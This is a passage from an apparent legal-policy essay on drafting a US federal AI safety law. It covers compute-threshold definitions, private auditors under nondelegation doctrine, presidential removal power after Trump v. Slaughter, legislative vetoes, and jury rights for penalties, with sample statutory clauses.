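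The drafter of an AI law should probably aim for the criminal standard of clarity anyway. In *Sessions v. Dimaya* (2018), Justice Gorsuch questioned why civil laws should be allowed to be vaguer when their penalties can be harsher than those for many crimes. A fine of $1 million a day would be such a penalty.

*Johnson v. United States* (2015) helps distinguish safe from risky wording. A federal law lengthened sentences for people with earlier convictions for crimes that involved "a serious potential risk" of injury. Judges had to imagine how someone would ordinarily commit each crime and estimate how dangerous that would be. The Court struck down the provision, but said it did not doubt the constitutionality of laws that apply a similar standard to what a person actually did.

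The capability test in the earlier version of SB 1047 had a similar weakness. It depended on how well a person could "reasonably" expect a new model to perform compared with a 2024 model trained on more than 10^26 operations. The best models of the time had used half that many or fewer, so a developer would have had to guess how its own model compared with one that perhaps nobody had built. A statute that compared models' actual test results would be much easier to defend.

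Even a compute threshold can leave unclear which training counts. Developers first train a model to predict text and then train it further, often with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Suppose the first stage takes 8 × 10^25 operations and the second takes 4 × 10^25. The model exceeds a threshold of 10^26 only if both stages count. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Anthropic's figures include the later training, but another developer might leave it out.

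The later stage of training can matter a great deal for safety. Radar Digital reports that three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. A definition that counted only pretraining would ignore the training that produced most of that improvement.

An agency can also cause a notice problem by changing a definition and applying it to the past. In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2012), the Supreme Court set aside findings that broadcasters had violated indecency rules by airing brief swearing and nudity, because the FCC had adopted its stricter policy only after the broadcasts. A new AI threshold should therefore create duties only from the date it takes effect. The agency could still require a company to test an existing model that it continues to use, but should not punish the company for skipping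 those tests before that date.

### A draft definition

Congress could combine these features in a clause like this:

> (a) A covered model is an AI model that—
>
> (1) has used, or under its developer's training plan will use, more than 10^25 operations, counting every stage of training and the production of training data by other models; or
>
> (2) the Secretary has designated under subsection (c).
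>
> (b) Every 12 months, the Secretary shall issue a rule that confirms or changes the number in subsection (a)(1), or replaces it with a measure of capability, so that this Act covers the models most likely to contribute to a harm named in section 5. The Secretary shall consider—
>
> (1) the fewest operations used to train any model that failed a test under this Act;
>
> (2) recent changes in the efficiency of training; and
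>
> (3) the number and size of the developers the rule would cover.
>
> (c) The Secretary shall designate any other model that scores at least as well on the tests under this Act as the median covered model. The developer's duties begin 30 days after it receives written notice.
>
> (d) Notwithstanding the Administrative Procedure Act, the Secretary shall allow 20 days for comment on a proposed rule under subsection (b) and issue the final rule within 80 days of the proposal. White House review may not extend this deadline. The rule may take effect on publication and applies only to later conduct.
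>
> (e) If the Secretary misses a 12-month deadline under subsection (b), any number then in force under subsection (a)(1) falls to one-fourth of its value, but not below 10^24, until the Secretary issues the rule.
>
> (f) A developer that, together with its affiliates, spent less than $50 million on computing in the previous year has duties under this Act only for models designated under subsection (c).

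Subsection (a) sets a statutory default that applies from the first day and gives developers a number they can check before they begin training. Under the phrase about training data, a developer that uses most of its compute on a larger model and then trains a smaller one on that model's answers cannot count only the second step.

Subsection (b) lets the Secretary change both the number and the measure. Judging by the supercomputer rules, both will probably need to change eventually. The link to the harms named in section 5 supplies the intelligible principle, and a court can check the Secretary's choice against the listed factors. Congress could also put the power to switch to a capability measure in its own subsection, since a judge who favored a stricter nondelegation test would be most likely to object to that power.

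The designation power in subsection (c) resembles one in the European Union's AI Act. That law presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, but the European Commission may add a model below that threshold if it has equivalent capabilities. The American version should survive a vagueness challenge because it compares actual scores and gives each developer individual notice. To use this power, the Secretary would need authority elsewhere in the American Act to test models that the definition does not yet cover.

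If the Secretary missed the first deadline, the fallback in subsection (e) would lower the threshold from 10^25 to 2.5 × 10^24, which would give developers who wanted a higher number a strong reason to press for a rule. SB 1047, by contrast, would have kept the old threshold if the state agency did nothing. Because Congress wrote the formula in subsection (e), the reduction would not depend on any delegated judgment.

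Subsection (f) addresses much of Sacks's objection. A run of 10^26 operations cost more than $100 million at 2024 prices, so one of 10^25 would have cost more than $10 million. A start-up that trained one or two such models could stay below the $50 million limit, and as computing got cheaper it could train more. Because the subsection counts affiliates, a large company couldn't stay below the limit by dividing its training among subsidiaries.

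The number in subsection (a)(1) does not depend on any of the Secretary's powers. If a court struck down subsection (b) or (c), a severability clause could keep that number in force, so the statute's duties would still apply to most of the largest models.

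## Outside auditors and industry standards

A regulator that updates its tests and definitions every year needs people who understand frontier models, and most of those people work for AI companies or private evaluators. Many proposals therefore give part of the regulator's work to private organizations. Congress may use these organizations' help, but the private nondelegation doctrine bars it from giving them the government's power to decide.

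### Why AI proposals rely on private expertise

The simplest proposal is to require developers to hire outside firms to audit their safety claims. The evaluator METR showed how useful outsiders can be when it reported on the Hugging Face break-in within about a month.

Some proposals would go further and have the government license private verification bodies to decide whether a developer's models are safe enough. Fathom's Andrew Freedman hopes competition among verifiers would keep their methods up to date. A verifier can also pay higher salaries than a federal agency and change a test without months of rulemaking.

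Industry groups write technical standards too. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published one for managing AI systems, ISO/IEC 42001, in 2023. Since 1995, federal law has required agencies to use private consensus standards where practical, and many safety rules for buildings and machinery began as private standards.

Voters cannot remove a private auditor, and an industry group may write rules that suit its largest members. These concerns are the main reasons for a separate limit on delegating government power to private parties.

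### The coal and railroad cases

In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the producers of two-thirds of the country's coal agree with miners' representatives on maximum working hours for the whole industry. A small mine had to accept terms its competitors had negotiated. The Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form," because the business interests of those making the rules often conflicted with the interests of those who had to follow them.

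Congress then passed a new law under which boards of coal producers only proposed minimum prices, and a federal commission could approve, reject or change them. The Court upheld that system in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940). The boards worked under the commission's "authority and surveillance," and the commission set the prices.

The Amtrak cases tested an arrangement between these two. Amtrak, the national passenger railroad, runs most of its trains on tracks that freight railroads own. In 2008 Congress told Amtrak and the Federal Railroad Administration to write performance standards together, with an arbitrator to settle disagreements. The freight railroads sued because regulators could penalize them for delaying Amtrak's trains.

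A federal appeals court struck down the arrangement in 2013 because it considered Amtrak a private company. The Supreme Court set that ruling aside in 2015, holding that Amtrak counts as part of the government for this purpose. (The President appoints most of its board.) The appeals court ruled against the law again in 2016 because due process does not allow even a government-controlled business to regulate its competitors. In 2018 the same court removed the arbitration clause and upheld the rest, because without it Amtrak could not impose a standard that the agency opposed.

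Congress could therefore probably let a group of large AI labs regulate a smaller rival if a federal agency had the power to reject the group's decisions, but a federal charter alone would not make the arrangement constitutional.

### What Consumers' Research allows

*Consumers' Research*, the 2025 case about telephone subsidies, also involved a private nonprofit that helps the FCC run the subsidy fund and prepares the quarterly estimates used to set carriers' payments.

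In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court held that an agency may take recommendations from a private body as long as the agency makes the decision. The case involved a private company that helps the FCC calculate how much telecom carriers must pay into a fund that subsidizes phone and internet service. The FCC appoints the company's board, approves its budget, and reviews its figures before publishing the payment rate. The FCC then has 14 days to change the rate, which otherwise becomes final without another decision. An agency can therefore rely on private work without redoing all of it, provided that it has a real chance to correct the result.

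The Court also rejected the Fifth Circuit's theory that a broad grant of power to an agency and the agency's use of a private helper could be unconstitutional together even if each was lawful alone. This ruling helps an AI statute, which would probably combine the two. Justice Jackson joined the majority and wrote separately to question whether the private nondelegation doctrine should exist.

But the subsidy company mostly does arithmetic. An AI auditor would have to judge whether a model could help someone build a weapon, and an agency without experts of its own might just accept the auditor's judgment. A court would have more reason to ask whether the agency had made the decision itself.

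### The horseracing litigation

Horse racing provides the fullest test of a private body that both writes and enforces federal rules. In 2020 Congress replaced differing state rules on doping and racetrack safety with national ones. It assigned the drafting and enforcement to the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, a private nonprofit overseen by the FTC. Four of the Authority's nine board members come from the industry.

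At first, the FTC had to approve any rule that was consistent with the Act. When people objected to a rule on horseshoes, the agency replied that it could not question the Authority's policy choices. In November 2022, the Fifth Circuit held the Act unconstitutional for that reason. Within weeks, Congress amended the Act to let the FTC "abrogate, add to, and modify" the Authority's rules. Congress took the wording from the law governing FINRA, a private body that polices stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

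The amendment settled the dispute over the Authority's power to write rules, but not over its power to enforce them. The Authority can investigate people in the industry, demand their records, search their property, fine them and sue them. Anyone it punishes can ask an administrative law judge, and then the FTC, to consider the case afresh, but the penalty normally applies during that review.

| Appeals court | May the Authority write rules under the amended Act? | May it enforce them? | Latest ruling |
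|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Circuit | Yes | No | June 2026 |
| Sixth Circuit | Yes | Yes | December 2025 |
| Eighth Circuit | Yes | Yes, by a divided panel | 2024, later vacated |

On June 30, 2025, three days after *Consumers' Research*, the Supreme Court vacated all three courts' rulings and told them to reconsider. The Fifth and Sixth Circuits each reached the same result as before. The Eighth had not ruled again by July 2026, according to *Off to the Races* (2026), a summary of the litigation by the law firm FBT Gibbons.

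The Sixth Circuit reasoned that the FTC has ultimate control because it can write rules limiting the Authority's searches and subpoenas, and can reverse any penalty. The judges left complaints about particular investigations for later cases. Sauer and colleagues, defending the Act for the government, gave the example of a jockey accused of using the whip too often. The Authority watches a video of the race and decides, but the FTC can watch the same video and disagree. They argued that the Authority has in effect only made a recommendation in that case.

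In *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black* (2026), Judge Duncan wrote for the Fifth Circuit that government review at the end of the enforcement process comes too late, because a private body has already searched someone's property and demanded their records. He compared the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Act to a city that lets car enthusiasts pull over speeding drivers and write tickets while the police review only the fines, an arrangement in which most people would say the enthusiasts enforce the speed limit.

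According to the ruling, a veterinarian still had two buckets of a newly banned substance in his trailer two weeks after the ban began. The Authority's investigators searched the trailer, fined him $5,000 and barred him from practice for 14 months. The FTC declined to review the case. By June 2026 the Authority's website listed more than 3,300 enforcement rulings.

The Fifth Circuit also refused to assume that the FTC could fix the problem by requiring the Authority to get permission for each search or lawsuit. Congress had given those powers to the Authority, and an agency cannot rewrite a statute. Duncan contrasted the FTC with the SEC, which can enforce FINRA's rules itself, take away FINRA's enforcement role and remove its directors for cause.

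The Fifth Circuit has the better argument about lawsuits, because the Act gives the FTC no part in the Authority's decision to seek an injunction. Its argument about fines is weaker, because the FTC can cancel them or put them on hold. The court could have ruled on the two separately, but it declared all the enforcement provisions invalid.

In August 2026 the government and the Authority asked the Supreme Court to review that decision. Until the justices settle the question, Congress should write AI safety laws that satisfy the Fifth Circuit, since an AI developer or trade group based in Texas could challenge them there.

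### An auditor that reports to the agency

The safest design has an auditor test a model and send its findings to the Secretary of Commerce, who decides what to do. The auditor's role would be very close to the one the Court approved in *Consumers' Research*. It also resembles financial auditing, since public companies have long had to hire independent accountants to check the accounts they file with the SEC.

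The main danger is that Congress might give the auditor too many powers. Running a listed test on a model is technical work, but demanding employees' private messages or entering a data center over the owner's objection is much closer to what the Fifth Circuit condemned. The Secretary should issue any such demand and may then send the auditor to collect the evidence.

The statute should also bar auditors from owning shares in AI developers or doing other paid work for them. The horse owners' due process claim failed in the Fifth Circuit partly because the Act kept people with a financial interest in racehorses out of the Authority's independent seats. For AI, the rule would also improve safety, because an auditor hoping to sell consulting services to a developer has a reason to be lenient.

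### A certificate that developers need before release

Suppose instead that the law said, "No developer may release a covered model without a certificate from a licensed auditor." The auditor's refusal would block the release without any decision by the government. The Supreme Court struck down a similar requirement in *Washington ex rel. Seattle Title Trust Co. v. Roberge* (1928). Seattle required a charity to get the consent of nearby landowners before building a larger home for elderly poor people. The neighbors could refuse for selfish reasons, and no official could overrule them.

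Private bodies already certify phones and other radio equipment before sale, under FCC supervision and using technical limits the FCC wrote. Supporters of private certificates can cite this example, but an AI auditor with no agreed tests to apply would have far more discretion than those bodies do.

Congress can repair this design by making the Secretary decide each case:

> (a) No developer may release a covered model until the Secretary approves the release.
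>
> (b) A licensed auditor shall run the tests under this Act and send the full results and a recommendation to the Secretary and the developer. If no auditor accepts the work within 30 days of the developer's request, the Secretary shall run the tests.
>
> (c) Within 30 days of receiving the results, the Secretary shall review them independently and approve or refuse the release. The auditor's recommendation has no legal effect of its own.
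>
> (d) Only the Secretary may issue a subpoena, order an inspection, seek a penalty or bring a lawsuit under this Act.

In subsection (a), Congress itself bars untested models from the market, so a dangerous model stays blocked while the Secretary considers the test results. The second sentence of subsection (b) stops auditors from blocking a release by refusing to test the model. Subsection (d) writes control of enforcement into the statute because the Fifth Circuit would not let an agency add that control later by rule.

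The Secretary's review under subsection (c) must be substantive. With about five frontier labs each releasing a model every month, the Secretary would have about 60 decisions a year. If each took 20 working days of staff time, the reviews would require 1,200 days a year, or about six full-time employees. They would need to be very good, but six is a small number for a federal agency.

The Secretary does not need to choose the auditors' directors. The FTC does not appoint the Authority's board or approve its budget, but the Fifth Circuit still accepted the rule-writing system because the FTC has the final say on the rules. Critics also object that anyone who holds government power must be appointed the way federal officers are. The Fifth Circuit rejected this objection because the Authority is a private company, but Berry (2026) was still raising it in December, in *Private Entities That Wield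 Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause*. The objection would be much harder to make against an auditor that only gives advice.

Congress could also let whistleblowers sue developers, as the False Claims Act lets private people sue companies that defraud the government. Duncan distinguished the False Claims Act from the horseracing law because the government can take over a whistleblower's case, veto a settlement or have the case dismissed. An AI statute should give the Justice Department the same powers.

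### Standards that change automatically

The riskiest design is a law that requires developers to follow an industry body's security standards "as amended from time to time." The body could then change federal law by revising its standards. If its members were the largest labs, they could add a requirement that only a company with its own data centers could meet, and a smaller developer would have a strong claim under *Carter Coal*.

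One important counterexample is the SEC's recognition of a private board's accounting standards. New standards take effect without a separate SEC vote on each one. That system has worked for decades, and the SEC keeps the power to set different standards. Even so, Congress should not rely on it for AI, because a court that followed the Fifth Circuit's reasoning would want to know that the agency had a chance to reject a standard before it became binding.

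The usual fix is to adopt a dated version of the standard. A law could require developers to follow ISO/IEC 42001:2023, the edition that existed when Congress voted. If ISO later published a stricter or weaker edition, the legal duty would stay the same until the Secretary adopted the new one by rule. Under existing federal regulations, an agency that incorporates a private standard likewise adopts only the edition it has approved.

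A standard tied to one edition can become outdated, but the Secretary could update it quickly using the 80-day procedure suggested for changing the definition of a covered model. The Secretary could propose a new edition soon after its publication and make it binding within three months. The Secretary must be free to reject or rewrite any part of it on policy grounds. Letting the Secretary check only whether the new edition is consistent with the statute would repeat the mistake in the original horseracing law.

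Congress should also require free public access to any standard it makes binding. ISO charges for copies of its standards, and a small developer should not have to pay to read the rules it must follow.

### Companies that write their own rules

California's 2025 law requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A federal version could fine a company for violating its own framework. Such a law may look like an extreme form of private delegation, since the company writes the rule that the government enforces.

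The constitutional objection is fairly weak. The coal producers in *Carter Coal* imposed terms on their competitors, whereas a developer's safety policy binds only the developer. Congress has made the basic rule that a company must keep its published commitments. Airlines already work under a stricter version of this arrangement. They write their own maintenance programs, which the Federal Aviation Administration approves and enforces.

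The safety objection is stronger because a company could weaken its promises and still obey the law. For example, if it promises not to release any model that scores above 50 on a hacking test and its new model scores 60, it could raise the limit to 70 the day before the release. Fines for broken promises also give a careful company a reason to promise less.

Congress could prevent this by listing what every policy must contain, including the results that would make the company withhold a model. It could also require the Secretary to approve any weaker policy before it takes effect. The statute would need criteria for that approval, because the Secretary would be helping to decide how much risk is acceptable.

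One company's policy should never bind another automatically. If a law required every developer to follow "the safety practices of most frontier developers" and there were five such companies, any three could adopt an expensive practice to hurt the other two. Congress could instead tell the Secretary to consider common industry practices when writing a rule for everyone.

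## Who controls the regulator and who may impose penalties

If the Secretary of Commerce decides whether each model may be released, the President can fire a Secretary who blocks a release the White House wants. For most of the past century, Congress could have reduced that risk by giving the decision to an independent commission. The Supreme Court largely ruled out that option in June 2026. Other recent rulings determine when a developer can demand a jury trial before paying a fine.

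### Why some want an independent regulator

The few frontier labs are rich and politically prominent. A President might want a friendly company's model approved quickly, or a critic's model held back. An official whom the President can fire at will has a strong reason to go along.

Congress has usually assigned regulation to a commission like the FTC, which has five members, no more than three of them from one party, serving staggered seven-year terms. The law let the President remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office." The Supreme Court upheld this protection in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), after President Roosevelt had fired a commissioner who opposed his policies. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors, is probably the closest existing model for an AI regulator.

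A regulator's independence from the President does not always improve safety. A careless commissioner with a seven-year term could keep approving dangerous models long after voters elect a more cautious President.

### What the Court decided in Slaughter

In March 2025, President Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners. He said only that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and did not accuse them of neglect or misconduct. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on June 29, 2026, six Supreme Court justices ruled for the President and overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*.

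Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives the executive power to one President, who needs officers to help carry out the laws. Voters can hold the President responsible for what those officers do, he argued, only if the President can fire them. Roberts also relied on the 1789 debates over the first government departments. He read them to show that Congress decided the President already had the power to remove officers, so no statute could limit it.

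The FTC exercises executive power when it writes binding rules, decides cases against companies in-house and sues for penalties. Roberts wrote that an agency carrying out Congress's commands against private parties uses executive power, "no ifs, ands, or quasis about it." An AI regulator that could refuse to approve a model would almost certainly be using executive power too.

Justice Sotomayor dissented, joined by Justices Kagan and Jackson. She pointed out that the Constitution has no provision for removing such officers and that Congress and more than a dozen Presidents had relied on *Humphrey's Executor*. Presidents already influenced the commissions by choosing their chairs and shaping their budgets. She added that without removal protection, a President can evade a party-balance rule by firing everyone from the other party. The FTC's two remaining members were both Republicans.

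The majority replied that officials who are independent of the President are still subject to politics, because they tend to depend more on Congress. That is a reasonable point about AI, since a commission worried about its budget might give in to legislators from a state with large labs. But the reply does not address Sotomayor's concern that one person can now direct every regulator.

Justice Gorsuch, who joined the majority, shared some of that concern. He suspected that Congress had given agencies broad power to write rules partly because it thought the President could not control them. He urged the Court to respond by enforcing the nondelegation and major questions doctrines more strictly. A vaguely worded AI statute therefore carries more legal risk after *Slaughter*, because the justices know that the President will effectively hold the powers it grants.

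The Supreme Court did not decide whether Congress may still protect lower-ranking officials and civil servants from dismissal. Gillian Metzger, a law professor quoted by the ABA Journal, thought the ruling was strikingly broad and could give the President direct control over virtually all federal employees. In AI regulation, this matters most for the engineers who run and score the tests. Gorsuch noted that a 2026 regulation exempts tens of thousands more policy-related jobs from the usual protections against dismissal. Congress could state that testing staff do not make policy and keep those protections for them. Older precedents support this approach, though Sotomayor feared that the majority's reasoning could undermine them.

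Congress would gain little by writing removal protection into an AI statute in the hope that a future Court will change its mind. The law firm Paul, Weiss notes that the justices did not decide whether the rest of the FTC's statute survives or the agency's past actions remain valid. In earlier cases the Court removed the unlawful protection and left the agency in place. But a developer could still cite an invalid protection when challenging any order to withdraw a model.

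### The Federal Reserve exception

On the same day, the Supreme Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve, the country's central bank. President Trump had tried to fire Lisa Cook, one of its governors, over alleged mortgage fraud. In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), a 5–4 majority let her stay in office while her case continues because the President had not given her proper notice and a chance to respond. The majority also held that Congress may protect the governors from removal at will. It saw the Federal Reserve as the successor to the First and Second Banks of the United States, which Congress created in 1791 and 1816 and which operated outside the President's control.

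Supporters of an independent AI regulator could argue that it should be protected for the same reasons as the Federal Reserve. Decisions about AI approvals, like those about interest rates, are technical, and a President might be tempted to relax approvals for a short-term gain. But the Federal Reserve's exception rests on history as well as on the importance of its work. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) describes it as the only exception so far and suggests that the Court might look for similar precedents from the founding era before making another. AI regulation has no obvious precedent of that kind. Sotomayor thought even the Nuclear Regulatory Commission would probably lose its independence.

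Congress could not easily solve the problem by putting the AI regulator inside the Federal Reserve. The Supreme Court said in a footnote that it was not suggesting Congress could give the bank new regulatory powers "attenuated from monetary policy." An AI regulator's work, such as deciding whether a model can help someone build a weapon, is unrelated to monetary policy.

Congress might have a better chance of protecting the judges of a specialized court from removal. The justices left open whether it may protect the judges of bodies such as the Tax Court, so it could try to create a similar court for disputes over AI approvals. But DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court in Washington allowed the President to remove members of two labor and civil service boards without cause. The day after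 *Slaughter*, the Supreme Court refused to hear a former member's appeal. Those boards mostly decide cases, as an AI court would, which suggests that protection for its judges might also fail.

An AI court would also do little about a Secretary who approved too much. A developer would appeal a refusal, but others could challenge a dangerous approval only if the statute allowed it and they had a concrete injury.

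### An independent body that only investigates

Congress may still create independent bodies to help with its own work. In *Slaughter*, Roberts repeated *Buckley v. Valeo*'s (1976) distinction between suing to enforce the law, which is executive, and gathering information for Congress, which need not be. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules "Independent" Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026) mentions agencies in the legislative branch as a possible exception.

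Congress could use that opening to set up an AI incident board within the legislative branch. Its experts could investigate events like the Hugging Face break-in, test models that developers supply voluntarily, and publish their findings. If a company withheld documents the board needed, a congressional committee could subpoena them. An executive-branch board would be riskier, since Sotomayor's list of exposed agencies includes the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical disasters.

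The board could not make the final decision on a release. A law that banned "any model that the board finds unsafe" would turn the board's report into a licensing decision, and the board would be using executive power.

Even without that power, the board could make political interference harder to hide. Suppose a model fails a hacking test and the Secretary approves it anyway after a call from the White House. If the board had run the same test, it could publish the score the next day. Congress could then hold hearings, and a court reviewing the approval would have evidence from outside the Secretary's department.

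### What Congress can still require

The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) describes several ways for Congress to limit the President's influence without limiting the President's power to fire officials. Their main drawback is that they cause delay.

| Tool | How it limits the President | Effect on speed |
|---|---|---|
| Senate confirmation | Senators can reject a nominee or ask for commitments first. | Daily decisions are unaffected, but a post may stay empty for months. |
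| Quorum rule | A President who fires too many commissioners leaves the agency unable to act. | The agency may stop working altogether. |
| Supermajority vote | The President's party needs at least one vote from the other side. | Every disputed decision takes longer. |
| Procedural duties | The agency must publish evidence and reasons that a court can check. | The delay ranges from days to months, depending on the procedure. |
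| Narrower powers | There is less power to misuse. | Listed dangers cause no delay, but a new one may need a new statute. |

The value of a quorum rule depends on what happens when the regulator does nothing. If a five-member commission needs four members to act and the President fires two, it can no longer act. If the law bans the release of covered models until the commission approves them, no new ones can come out, and developers will press the President to fill the seats. But if companies may release any model the commission has not blocked, they can release every new model, because the commission can no longer block any. Congress should therefore pair a quorum rule with an approval requirement.

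Supermajority votes work best for decisions that loosen the rules. The statute could require four votes to approve a model that failed a test, while letting the chair alone order a 14-day halt. It should fix the number at four, because if it required "four-fifths of the members in office," the President could fire the two who objected and let the other three approve the model unanimously.

A commission is too slow for routine work. At about 60 releases a year, the rate assumed earlier for the review of auditors' results, it would have to vote more than once a week. It would be better to let the Secretary handle ordinary approvals and emergency halts, and to send only the exceptions to a commission.

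Procedural duties delay decisions less if Congress chooses them carefully. Congress could require the Secretary to publish a model's scores and a written explanation five days before an approval takes effect. For an emergency halt, the explanation could follow within two days. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned such general procedural rules. These duties cannot stop a determined President, but they make it harder for the Secretary to approve a model for reasons that would look bad if published.

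Congress could also rely on state attorneys general, whom the President cannot fire. They answer to their own voters, and several federal laws already let them sue. Developers might object that this takes control of federal law away from the President, a concern the Court raised in *Printz*. Letting the states enforce the law alongside the Secretary would be easier to defend than leaving enforcement to the states alone.

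### Who may order a halt

The Appointments Clause also affects who can block a model. The President must nominate principal officers, such as the Secretary of Commerce, and the Senate must confirm them. Congress may let a department head appoint inferior officers, who have less authority and work under a superior's supervision.

Suppose the statute let the director of the Commerce Department's AI testing center, whom the Secretary had appointed, block a release. If nobody could overrule the director, a developer would argue that only a principal officer may hold such power. A similar argument succeeded in *United States v. Arthrex* (2021), which involved patent judges whom the Secretary of Commerce had appointed and whose decisions no superior in the executive branch could review. The Court solved the problem by letting the Senate-confirmed head of the patent office review their rulings.

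An AI statute can avoid the same challenge with one sentence:

> The Director may halt the release or use of a covered model for up to 14 days, and the Secretary may reverse or change the Director's order at any time.

The halt would take effect at once, without waiting for the Secretary, but a Secretary under political pressure could cancel it an hour later. Congress could require the Secretary to give written reasons for canceling a halt, but it could not make the Director's decision final without also requiring the Senate to confirm the Director. A confirmed Director would still be removable at will.

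### Why Congress cannot keep a veto for itself

If Congress cannot protect the regulator from the President, it may want to supervise the regulator directly. A bill might let the Secretary permit a very large training run "unless either the House or the Senate objects within 60 days." That would be a legislative veto, which the Supreme Court held unconstitutional in *INS v. Chadha* (1983).

Jagdish Chadha overstayed his student visa. The Attorney General decided to let him remain in the United States, but the House used a veto provision in the immigration statute to overturn the decision. The Court ruled for Chadha because changing a person's legal rights in this way is a legislative act, which both chambers must pass and present to the President. Congress had written nearly 300 of these veto provisions into law over 50 years. In *Slaughter*, Roberts cited *Chadha* as proof that long practice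 cannot make an unconstitutional arrangement valid.

Congress can lawfully overturn a regulator's decision with a joint resolution, which must pass both chambers and go to the President, as a bill does. The Congressional Review Act of 1996 provides a fast procedure for overturning agency rules this way. But the President could veto the resolution, and overriding the veto would take 290 representatives and 67 senators if every member voted.

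Congress can avoid that problem by requiring its own approval before a permission takes effect. The statute could ban the largest training runs and let the Secretary recommend exceptions, each needing a joint resolution of approval. A majority in either chamber could then keep the ban in place by voting no. This has nearly the same effect as the veto in *Chadha*, but it is lawful because the ban itself went through both chambers and the President. This process would be far too slow for ordinary releases, so Congress should use it only for a few of the most dangerous steps.

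A two-year expiry date on the Secretary's power to grant exceptions would work similarly, as long as the ban itself did not expire.

Congress could also let the Secretary tighten a threshold but require a new statute to loosen it. The draft definition of a covered model lets the Secretary change the compute threshold every year. A President who wanted to free the largest labs from the Act could press for 10^28 operations, roughly ten times the highest public estimate for any model. A court might reject so high a number as contrary to the Act's purpose, but the case could take a year or more. Congress could prevent this with a short addition:

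> The Secretary may not set the number in subsection (a)(1) above 10^26.

The Secretary could still lower the number quickly, or raise it from 10^25 up to the ceiling. If the ceiling eventually brought in too many ordinary companies, the exemption for companies that spend little on computing would protect the smaller ones, and Congress could raise the ceiling for the rest.

### Fines and the right to a jury

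The Seventh Amendment preserves the right to a jury in "suits at common law," which limits how an agency may punish a developer. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the SEC had used its own proceedings to find a hedge fund manager liable for securities fraud and fine him and his firm $300,000. The Supreme Court held that he was entitled to a jury. It gave most weight to the remedy, because traditionally only courts of law, which used juries, imposed fines meant to punish. The Court also reasoned that securities fraud closely resembles fraud under the common law, the rules that judges developed over centuries.

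Cases involving "public rights," such as taxes, immigration and patents, are an exception. The Court has also let agencies impose some fines without a jury for breaking technical rules that had no common-law equivalent, including workplace safety rules in *Atlas Roofing* (1977). That precedent might cover a developer that skipped a required hacking test, but one that lied about the results would have a much better claim to a jury, because lying resembles fraud. Congress should assume that any substantial fine may need a jury.

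A Supreme Court ruling from June 4, 2026, shows how to provide for a jury without taking agencies out of the process. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains that the FCC ordered four phone companies to pay a total of nearly $200 million for mishandling customers' location data. The companies argued that the FCC had punished them without a jury. The Court disagreed, 8 to 1, because the orders were not binding. A company could refuse to pay, and the Justice Department would then have to prove the whole case to a jury before the government could collect anything.

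Refusing to pay carried no extra penalty or interest, and the FCC could not use an unpaid order against the company elsewhere. The SEC, by contrast, could collect its fines by taking money from a person's wages. Yale Journal on Regulation's *Finding Jarkesy’s Limit* points out that the Court relied partly on an explicit statutory right to a jury, so an AI statute should state that right too:

> (a) If the Secretary finds that a developer has violated this Act, the Secretary may propose a penalty after giving the developer notice and a chance to respond. (b) The developer need not pay unless a federal court orders payment. Either side may demand a jury, which shall decide the facts without deferring to the Secretary. (c) Until the court rules, no interest accrues, and the Secretary may not hold the unpaid penalty against the developer in any other decision. The Secretary may still consider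 test results and other evidence of a model's danger. (d) The Secretary may sue for the penalty without the Justice Department.

Without subsection (c), the Secretary could make the proposed penalty binding in practice by refusing to approve the developer's next model until it paid. Subsection (d) responds to the point in the Congressional Research Service's analysis that the Justice Department may decline to sue because it has other priorities. Since the President controls both departments, subsection (d) would help with delay but not with political pressure.

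E&E News' *Justices steer clear of energy enforcement in FCC fight* reports that the Energy Department and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission already follow a similar system under several laws, including the Atomic Energy Act. Congress could instead let the developer choose at the start between an agency hearing and a federal court. A developer that chose the agency would voluntarily give up its right to a jury, and the case might end sooner.

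### Fines, orders to stop and refusals to approve

A fine works poorly in an emergency because a jury may not reach a verdict for years. Other remedies work faster and raise fewer jury-trial problems.

| | Fine | Order to stop | Refusal to approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Punish a past violation | Prevent further harm | Keep a dangerous model off the market |
| Is there a jury right? | Usually, before the government collects | No, if the order only restrains future conduct | Probably not |
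| Who decides? | The Secretary proposes, and a jury decides liability | A judge, or the Secretary subject to court review | The Secretary, subject to court review |
| Likely time | Years | Days or weeks | As long as the statute allows, such as 30 days |

Injunctions have a different history from fines. English and early American courts of equity issued them without juries, and the Seventh Amendment did not change that. If a developer released a model that had failed its tests, the Secretary could ask a judge to order the model's withdrawal that week and could seek a fine later.

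The right to a jury is less settled when a regulator refuses to approve a model, since neither *Jarkesy* nor *FCC v. AT&T* concerned a license. A developer's claim to a jury would be fairly weak, even if it argued that losing $500 million in sales is worse than any fine. A refusal based on the model's test results does not punish past conduct or take money for the government. The developer would still be entitled to reasons for the refusal and to a court's review.

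The claim would become much stronger if the Secretary used refusals as punishment. If a developer lied about last year's model and the Secretary refused to consider any new model from it for two years, a court could see the refusal as a penalty. The Secretary should instead require extra tests of the new model, because the earlier lie is a good reason to doubt the developer's own results. Gorsuch would probably want courts to decide even more of these disputes, because his opinion in *Slaughter* calls for judges and juries to decide cases about private rights.

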